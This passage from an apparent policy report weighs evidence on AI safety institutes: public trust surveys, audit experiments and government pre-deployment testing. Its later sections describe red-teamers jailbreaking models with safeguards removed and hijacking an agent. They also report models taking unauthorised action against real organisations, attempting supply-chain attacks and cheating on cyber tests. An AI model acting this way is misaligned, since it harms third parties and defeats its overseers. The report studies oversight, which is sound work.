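| Adding all EU members instead | 47% (15) | 60% (15) |

Trust is lower in the countries with an institute, however those countries are counted. This doesn't show that institutes reduce trust, because governments didn't set them up at random. Britain and the United States, for example, have large AI industries, and a government may create an institute because the public already distrusts AI.

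The countries also differ in their general attitude to AI. In the same Ipsos survey, an average of 43% of people in the six countries said products using AI made them excited, compared with 54% in the other 24. Countries with more excitement tend to have more trust in the government to regulate AI (the correlation is about 0.7). Controlling for excitement in a simple regression reduces the gap in trust from 12 points to about 5, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. This adjustment is rough, because trust in the government could itself increase excitement about AI. Ipsos similarly suggests that low trust in the government may explain some of Americans' nervousness.

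Comparing neighbouring countries removes some regional differences, but the results conflict. Singapore is 8 points above the average of Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, but Britain is 10 points below Ireland, and France is 7 below Germany. Singapore's high figure probably has more to do with its government in general than with its institute. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, a Singaporean research centre, surveyed residents online. Its *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports that they trusted the national government, local universities and the military to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China.

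The choice of question can matter just as much. In the same spring, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55%, almost the same as the Ipsos average. However, the two surveys differ widely for individual countries. In the United States, 44% expressed trust in Pew's survey and 31% in Ipsos's. In Germany and the Netherlands, about two-thirds or more did in Pew's survey, but under half did in Ipsos's. Pew's phrase "your country" may bring to mind courts and civil servants, while Ipsos's "the government" may suggest the politicians in office. The two firms also recruit people differently. These differences of 13 points or more are at least as large as the 12-point gap between countries with and without an institute.

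Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their nation to regulate AI. An election can therefore change a country's trust figure even if its institute's work stays the same.

The largest international study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. Stanford HAI reports that 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work purposes. Trust was generally between 40% and 48% in North America and Europe and much higher in India, China and Nigeria. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than the country's population. The differences between countries remained after adjustment for age and education, so the makeup of the samples probably does not fully explain them. The Ipsos figures show roughly the same pattern, with more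 trust in several emerging economies. This suggests that the low trust in most of the six institute countries has broader causes than their institutes.

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) also analyses what drives trust in AI and acceptance of it. Such an analysis can show which beliefs people tend to hold together. If people who consider existing safeguards adequate also trust AI more, for example, the safeguards may have reassured them, or they may already have liked AI and assumed that somebody had made it safe. A survey that questions each person once cannot separate these explanations, and a government could not use either one to work out how much trust a new institute would add.

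### Changes over time

Comparing survey answers from one country over time avoids the differences between countries such as Singapore and the United States, but it requires answers from before the country's institute existed. The main surveys don't provide these. Ipsos first asked its question about government regulation in 2025. Pew's earlier American figure is from 2024, when the US institute was already operating.

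Pew's two surveys fall on either side of June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary gave the institute its new name and mandate. Between them, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. The change of mandate is an implausible cause, because the share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. People reacting to the quality of government testing would have little reason to split this way. The change of president in January 2025 is a much better explanation.

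Gallup's surveys with Bentley University give no evidence that the institute affected public trust in businesses' use of AI, though they don't rule it out. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose for two years, reaching 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. The rise coincided with the institute's first years and the fall with its new mandate, but much else changed over the same period. Pew found that the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and 44% said they used it in 2026. In Gallup's data, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79% in the last year. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and this group had also become much more worried about jobs.

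The security incidents of summer 2026 will make later comparisons even harder, because the Fable dispute falls between surveys from early 2026 and those from the end of the year. Within three weeks, the public could read that someone had found a way around a leading model's safeguards, that the government had forced the model offline, and that it was available again. Anthropic said the government's decision affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Some people may have concluded that the government was protecting them, others that AI was more dangerous than they had thought or that officials were retaliating against the company. Any of these reactions could explain a change in trust after that summer.

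The usual remedy is to compare changes in trust rather than levels. If trust rises by 5 points in a country that sets up an institute and by 4 points in a similar country that does not, the estimated effect is 1 point. This works only if trust in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The Fable dispute also complicates this method. It began with an American order and was largely an American political fight, but it cut off users everywhere, so no country makes a clean comparison. The institute also tested the new safeguards, so the episode is partly an example of its work and partly an outside disturbance.

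### Whether people have heard of the institutes

No published survey appears to ask the public whether they have heard of their country's AI safety institute. This is a serious gap because people who don't know the institute exists cannot base their trust on its work.

In a January 2025 poll, the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, got round the problem by describing the US institute in a question. AIPI (2025) presents it as a government initiative to evaluate AI's capabilities and risks and to develop safety guidelines, with the aim of maximising AI's benefits and limiting harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. Answers to such a question measure how people react to a favourable description, which can differ considerably from their previous opinion of the institute, if they had one. The randomised studies of attitudes to audits and labels have a similar limitation,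 since they also give participants the information.

Awareness of related subjects suggests that few people know of the institutes. NatCen reports that in a survey of UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, 93% knew of driverless cars and 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI is used in welfare assessments. In the United States, barely half of Verasight's respondents had heard of Anthropic's Claude models, even in the week after the government's order against the company. The institutes are probably much less familiar than any of these, except perhaps the use of AI in welfare assessments, because they sell nothing to the public and keep many of their test findings confidential.

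Low awareness would also make a real effect almost impossible to detect. Suppose 10% of a country's adults know of the institute, and knowing of it raises the share of them who trust AI by 10 percentage points, which would be a large effect. The national figure would rise by 1 point, well within the 2.8-point margin of error of a survey like Verasight's. If about 30% of people trust AI to begin with, researchers would need roughly 33,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By comparison, Ipsos questioned about 23,000 people across 30 countries.

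A better survey could first ask people whether they had heard of the institute, then what they thought it did, and then whether they trusted it. Asking the same people again after the institute published a major finding would show whether those who noticed it had changed their minds, and how many of them mistook a test for a safety certificate.

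## Experiments on audits, labels and inspections

People who have heard that someone tests AI models probably differ in many other ways from people who haven't, and a survey can adjust for only some of those differences. If researchers instead randomly choose who reads about an audit, the two groups differ only by chance in politics, education and everything else. Any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must then come from what they read.

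No published experiment appears to have tested how a real AI safety institute affects trust or compliance. The closest experiments study audits of AI firms, certification labels and government agencies that use AI, and they measure trust. The evidence on compliance comes from other fields, mainly pollution control in India and restaurant inspection in California.

### Audits and labels for AI

In the most relevant experiment, 3,002 people answered questions about audits of AI. The researchers gave respondents information about audits and also used a conjoint design, in which people judge descriptions with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature matters to them. Respondents rewarded firms for performing audits, but they valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one.

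A company that agrees to an institute's test should gain some trust because the test is external. It may gain that trust before anyone has seen a result, which would help explain why companies volunteer. But a company with a badly flawed model can agree to a test as easily as a careful company can, and if the institute keeps the results confidential, the public cannot tell the two apart.

"External" can refer to a private auditing firm, a university or a government institute, and the Gallup survey suggests that people distinguish between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses similar polling to argue for private auditors, and adds that private firms can pay higher salaries and expand faster than government agencies. It also cites research from several industries which found that audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. That research is about perceived credibility,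 though, and people can trust an external auditor whose findings are wrong.

In a conjoint experiment in seven countries, citizens generally preferred public oversight to private self-regulation, and they preferred international arrangements to national ones. This slightly favors government institutes and their network. But because the alternative was self-regulation, the result doesn't show that citizens would prefer an institute to an independent private auditor.

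Labels are a simpler way to tell people about an audit. In one interview study, researchers showed twelve participants, ten of them women, a Swiss label for trustworthy digital services. A service earns the label only if independent auditors find that it meets every criterion in a published catalogue. The participants rated their trust in AI before and after seeing the label, both for minor uses such as music recommendations and for serious ones such as medical diagnosis, hiring and loans. Twelve participants are far too few to estimate an average effect, and people who rate the same system twice can guess what the researchers hope to see.

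Even a large effect in such a study would be hard to generalize to an institute. UK AISI's tests, unlike the Swiss label, have no pass mark, so the effect would apply mainly to people who mistake a government test for a certificate.

### Independence and competence

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, measured how much credibility researchers lose by having a stake in the result. Their randomised survey asked economists and a representative sample of the US public about economics papers whose authors had financial, professional or ideological interests. In an earlier version, they estimated that such interests reduced trust in a paper's conclusions by 30% on average (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024).

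An institute should avoid the most obvious part of this discount because it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. It can still have other conflicts of interest. The US institute has a mandate to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and any institute that tests by agreement needs to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it access. But the 30% figure applies to people who know about the conflict, and most of the public probably knows too little about the institutes to discount their findings.

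An experiment on policing gives some reason to think that expertise may not make up for doubts about an institute's independence. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, described police uses of AI to 4,200 respondents. They varied whether a local sheriff or the Federal Bureau of Investigation used the tool, whether it predicted crime or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the necessary resources and expertise. Respondents clearly preferred the local agency, but the agency's resources and expertise made no detectable difference to their views.

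Technical competence is the institutes' main selling point, and the reputation remedy in the game-theoretic models requires people to reward it. But people in this study didn't respond to competence even when told about it. The comparison is loose, since a police force uses AI on citizens and an institute only examines it. Some respondents may also have found a well-equipped police force more threatening, which would hardly be a concern with a well-equipped tester.

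People seem to care how well the AI itself works. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment in Britain on the use of AI to process visas and parking permits (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*). High accuracy, a right of appeal, more transparency and the absence of a private company each increased acceptance. An institute may therefore gain more public trust by publishing what it found about a model than by advertising how many experts it employs.

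Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave British respondents short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made either by people or with the help of AI. When the description stressed that AI made the service more efficient, trust in government rose, but respondents felt less in control. Both trust and the sense of control fell sharply when the description stressed that officials couldn't assess the system, that the government couldn't easily stop relying on it, or that citizens couldn't challenge its decisions.

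Many of an institute's findings resemble the second kind of description because they tell readers about a risk they may not have considered. Reading that a competent public body found the problem might offset some of this effect, but Wuttke and colleagues studied governments as users of AI, so their experiment did not test that possibility.

### Election audits

Election officials have a problem similar to the institutes', because vote audits almost always find some mistakes. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) ran several experiments with 2,000 Americans to test whether such audits reassure people.

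In one experiment, the control group read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. A second group also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups read this along with the size of the discrepancy, which was either 0.02% or 1% of the vote. Mentioning the audit without a number had almost no effect on confidence that the right candidate had won (an estimate of 0.005, with a standard error of 0.027). Adding a number raised confidence slightly, by 0.060 for the smaller discrepancy and 0.055 for the larger. Neither number significantly changed people's views on whether the election was secure or whether officials had counted votes as voters intended.

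Jaffe and colleagues estimated nine effects, and only two were statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is weak. But it suggests that an institute will gain little by announcing only that it has tested a model.

The conjoint experiment produced clearer differences. Respondents saw pairs of counties and chose the one whose election result they found more reliable. The counties varied randomly in how many ballots officials had audited, how large the discrepancy was, who did the audit, what happened to the results, which party won and which office was at stake.

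Whether a county published its audit results mattered most. Respondents favoured counties that posted the results publicly and avoided those that kept them secret. Giving the results to the media had a smaller positive effect. Respondents also preferred an audit of 10% of the ballots to one of 1%, and had more confidence in an outside contractor than in state or local officials. The number of discrepancies found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect.

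The result on secrecy is a concern for institutes that publish only part of their work, but it doesn't show that a secret audit is worse than none. Every county in the conjoint experiment had held an audit, and respondents had to pick one from each pair, so the result shows only that they preferred open audits to secret ones. The experiment also didn't test partial publication, which people might see as a reasonable compromise or as a sign that the institute had published only the good news.

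Small errors did little harm, which suggests that an institute could publish minor flaws without frightening people. Election audits have an advantage, though, because they usually end with a simple verdict that the right candidate won, and readers can weigh the errors against it. A finding like the one from the DualChem chemistry tests has no such verdict.

The preference for outside contractors also depended on party, with Republicans and independents favouring them and Democrats trusting them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the 2020 election, after which Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to review the vote and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. One political fight can therefore change which auditors people consider independent. The same could happen to an institute that voters come to associate with a particular president, however good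 its testing is.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The respondents in these experiments could not check whether an auditor's report was true, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat could, because pollution is measurable.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to take readings on three visits a year and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. Among plants in the study that disclosed the price, the average was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so it is likely that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

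In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the reform, and the rest kept the old rules. A lottery assigned an auditor to each reformed plant, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

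Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The invented figures tended to fall just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted no attention. The shares of dust and smoke particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit were as follows:

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Independent rechecks |
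|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed rules | 39% | 14% |

Some false reporting evidently continued after the reform. Several audit firms worked in the same year at plants covered by the new rules and at plants that were not, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Compliance changed so little because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and many of them remained above the limit.

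The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since an honest report put the worst polluters at much greater risk of severe punishment than other plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

An AI safety institute already shares one feature of the reformed system, since the government pays for its tests, but it lacks the random assignment of auditors. A company that tests by agreement can decline, limit the tester's access or go to a private evaluator that it expects to be more lenient, much as a Gujarat plant could choose its own auditor before the reforms. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. They do have some evidence that paying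 for accuracy helped on its own, because the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the bonuses began.

Like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, an institute could repeat a random sample of the evaluations that companies or private auditors report, instead of testing every important model itself. In Gujarat, rechecking one reading in five was enough, along with the other changes, to make most reports honest. Rechecking would be harder with AI, because a pollution reading has an agreed unit and method, while two competent teams can get different results from the same model by prompting it differently. The company would therefore have to supply a detailed record of how the original testers worked.

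The fall in pollution is much harder to generalise to AI safety institutes, because the Gujarat regulator had real powers and used them. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. The trial's closest parallel to an institute without powers is the regulator's treatment of plants only slightly over the limit, where accurate reports led to little punishment. The trial found no clear reduction in pollution among these plants. This comparison isn't randomised, and plants near the limit also had less pollution to cut. But it is consistent with the game-theoretic result that better detection does little unless somebody acts on the findings.

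Tax collection fits the same pattern. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of audit design for AI, notes that Americans are far more likely to pay the tax they owe on income that a bank or employer reports to the tax authority than on income they report themselves. A bank cannot punish customers who underpay their tax, but it reports to an agency that can. An institute could have a similar effect if its findings went to a regulator or a government buyer.

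### Restaurant hygiene grades

Customers could also supply the missing consequence if they see the inspection results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now customers could see the results. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event changed conditions for some businesses and not for others, roughly as a researcher might have done.

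In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (final version 2003), Jin and Leslie found that the grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. The cards also made restaurants' revenue respond to their scores, which it had not done before 1998. An A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

The fall in illness mattered to their argument because higher scores could mean either that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors had become more lenient now that a bad grade cost a restaurant money. The drop in hospitalizations suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner. The finding also had unusual political influence. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader,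 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health effect in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues showed that the health effect probably had another cause. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck Southern California a few years before Los Angeles introduced the grades. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. Between 1995 and 1999, food-borne illness admissions fell by about 17% after the grades began, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. Jin and Leslie's method, when applied to those other counties, also produced a "grading effect".

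The method also wrongly assumed that other digestive illnesses, which it used as an additional comparison, followed the same trend as food-borne illnesses outside Los Angeles. The two were moving in opposite directions. When Ho and colleagues allowed for separate trends and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the estimated effect was close to zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that there was a decline relative to California as a whole. They accept that it is pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state and insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Their finding could still hold if the grades also led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve their hygiene, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

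This neither proves nor rules out a health effect. For restaurants that had to display their grade, the corrected estimate for 1995 to 1999 is zero with a standard error of 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, which is compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. A few outbreaks account for most of the hospital admissions and can easily hide the effect of cleaner kitchens.

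Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue. The revenue result is more useful for AI safety institutes. The inspections were much the same before and after 1998, and customers responded only once they could see the grades. For customers, an institute that does not publish its results is like the Los Angeles inspectors before 1998.

An A grade added 5% to a restaurant's sales compared with a B. A similar gain from a good test result would not cover a developer's cost of compliance in the invented example from the game-theoretic models. Full sales there were worth 10 and compliance cost 2, so a 5% increase would be worth only about 0.5. Restaurant customers also had stronger reasons to respond than most users of AI, because a dirty kitchen endangers the customer rather than a stranger.

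Without the health result, it is also harder to tell whether the grades made kitchens cleaner or mostly changed how inspectors scored them. Earlier work by Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego. In New York, it found that scoring varied so much between inspectors that it undermined the grades' reliability. An AI safety institute would face similar pressure if its results affected sales. Companies could lobby it for easier tests or train their models to do well on known ones. Keeping the questions secret, as Scale AI does with DualChem, reduces the risk of such training, and an institute can still publish the scores.

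How inspection results are presented also matters. When the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second one. A long technical report on an institute's website is much easier to miss than a warning that appears while customers are choosing.

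Cities in Los Angeles County could decide whether to require restaurants to display their hygiene grade cards. Until a city did so, its restaurants received a card but could hide it. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene between voluntary and compulsory display. This gives some support to institutes that rely on consent, but restaurant owners may have been preparing for a rule they expected to reach them soon. By the end of 1998, it covered about 80% of the restaurants in the study. The owners also could not refuse inspection, whereas an AI company can refuse to be tested.

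Businesses don't always disclose good results. *Incomplete Disclosure* finds that, under a voluntary grading system, the better A-grade restaurants often did not display their grades. Weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants were more eager to display theirs because they had more to gain from standing out. If AI companies behave the same way, a customer who finds no published government test of a model can't tell whether the model did badly, the company was too well regarded to bother publishing the result, or no one tested the model.

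## What government testing has changed at AI companies

Companies have fixed a number of flaws that government testers reported, in one case within a business day. There is far less evidence that a test has delayed or stopped a release. Since 2024, companies and institutes have described their joint work in enough detail for an outsider to trace some findings to a fix. However, no researcher has randomly chosen which AI companies an institute tests, as the Gujarat team did with polluting plants.

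### How a pre-deployment test runs

In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models for testing before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced at the time that the US institute planned to work with UK AISI on feedback to the companies about possible safety improvements.

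The company decides which version of a model to give government testers. The version customers use is normally trained to refuse some requests and paired with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous material. If a tester asks this version for help with a weapon and gets none, the model may not know the answer, or the safeguards may be hiding it. Developers therefore often give testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

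Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave British and American testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to get past each layer of safeguards. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, which helped them refine their attacks, and read internal documents that included known weaknesses.

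OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards and let the testers read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out. This is much deeper access than customers get through the public interface, though neither company mentions letting the testers examine a model's inner workings.

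Testing happens in repeated rounds. For example, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week from May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Anthropic was in daily contact with testers during critical phases. In the United States, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, which a private tester could seldom offer.

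The company receives the findings and decides what to change, but the public usually hears little. The British and American institutes did publish joint reports on pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. A year later, UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. By then it had tested more than 30 models, but the headlines and summaries on its *Blog* had named only five company models as the subject of its tests.

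### How many tests the institutes have run

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) states that in May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before release, which it did not name. Two years later, the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of its parent department, DSIT, reported that UK AISI had over 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT's research budget allocated UK AISI £240 million over the four years from April 2026.

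According to the annual report, the institute has also tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That seems to be the total since it began in November 2023, because UK AISI gave the same figure for that period in December 2025. It tested 16 models in its first year, so it was testing roughly 15 a year.

In May 2026, the US body extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the AI company xAI. It also renegotiated the older ones to fit its new mandate. NIST reported that the body had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not yet released. This total and the British figure can't show which body does more, because NIST counts evaluations while the British department counts models, and NIST's total seems to include tests carried out after release.

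They also don't show results. DSIT lists UK AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", but the only indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That indicator would not change even if the institute's tests made frontier models much safer.

### Flaws that companies fixed

The best-documented American case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and kept attacking it after the July 2025 release. Its testers found two previously unknown flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When the testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user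 on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Of the published cases, this one comes closest to showing that an institute made a difference. OpenAI had already tested the product and judged it ready to release, so its own checks had presumably missed the flaws. Someone else might have found them later, in which case CAISI shortened users' exposure by an unknown amount of time. A flaw found before release is weaker evidence, because the company is still looking for flaws and might soon have found that one itself.

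Much of UK AISI's work with OpenAI took place before release. The institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many led to no change.

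According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. By the end of the work, finding one took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

But OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing and worked with other outside testers, so the safeguards would surely have improved somewhat without UK AISI. OpenAI adds that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the institute's privileged access. Attackers without that access would also have struggled to find them, so fixing them may have protected users less than one might expect from the number of reports.

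Anthropic says government testers developed a universal jailbreak that its classifiers failed to detect. In response, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just that exploit. It also patched several narrower weaknesses, but was still working on its response to a recent one when it published the account in September 2025. The testers found some of these weaknesses before release and others afterwards.

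UK AISI's director says its biosecurity work with the two companies found "dozens of vulnerabilities" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). The effort needed to find them is a better measure of progress. Testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but one model took about 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier. The testers were presumably also becoming more skilled, so the safeguards may have improved by more than that. However, this compares only two models, and the improvement includes everything the developers did on their own.

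### Effects on releases

Delaying a model can lose a company customers, so it is a bigger step than having engineers fix a flaw. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's findings have strengthened safeguards and informed companies' decisions about deployment. But no company appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of an institute's finding.

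The most striking case of restraint seems to have been a company's own decision. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. UK AISI also tested the model and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyber-attacks, but these tests largely overlapped with Anthropic's own.

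OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also one of the strongest models that UK AISI had tested on cyber tasks, and OpenAI released it to the public. The models and their safeguards differed, so both decisions may have been reasonable, but they suggest that a strong result in a government test doesn't by itself determine whether a company releases a model to the public.

The US government forced two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, but not because of an institute's test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a bypass found by Amazon researchers led to the June export controls. The researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* supports Anthropic's claim that existing models could already do this.

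Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that its own department had just treated as inadequate.

Amazon found the weakness, the Commerce Department imposed the penalty and CAISI checked the repair. Detection and punishment were therefore separate, as in the theoretical example of an institute that works alongside another authority. Anthropic then promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint testing. The export controls probably encouraged this offer, although Anthropic had already spent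 weeks working with officials on an executive order about frontier AI security.

A finding from that summer affected how Anthropic rated its models' risks, but apparently not its release plans. During a routine cyber test, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. One of them, Mythos 5, tried to slip harmful code into software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). A person rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

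Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behavior in cyber tests. Anthropic itself had reported three incidents in late July, so UK AISI's discovery was probably only part of the reason.

Anthropic nevertheless released its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in early September. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The company may also have done much of the training before it learned of the incident.

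UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The model's restriction to a set of US organisations doesn't explain the omission, because UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second case later that month, which followed a White House request to delay British access.

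OpenAI did let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which it released in the same week as Mythos 5.1. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding did not delay the release. OpenAI may have seen it beforehand and judged the risk acceptable, or UK AISI may have run this test after Astra was released.

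### Test software and guidance

UK AISI may have had a broader effect through its software. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, a free library for running tests on AI models. Inspect lets testers give a model tasks and tools, hold long exchanges with it, and use another model to grade the answers. Beaumont lists governments, companies and academics among the users of Inspect and related tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions several other national institutes and independent evaluators as users, including some in the United States.

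Shared software such as Inspect makes it easier for one tester to repeat another's work, so it would help an institute recheck companies' tests, as the engineering colleges rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat. But a company can use Inspect without letting anyone check its results, and the software does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Testers using the same software can still get different results. In 2026, UK AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power during a test changed both their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A company could make a model look less capable by setting a low limit on computing power, and a tester who missed cheating could overrate the model. This is why guidance on how to run and report tests matters.

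NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift was still open for comment in November 2026, so it is unlikely to have changed company practice yet. UK AISI's technical guidance came a month earlier and covers gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). UK AISI presented it as a view of which practices are most urgently needed and how it would develop them with industry, so it is closer to a work programme than a finished standard.

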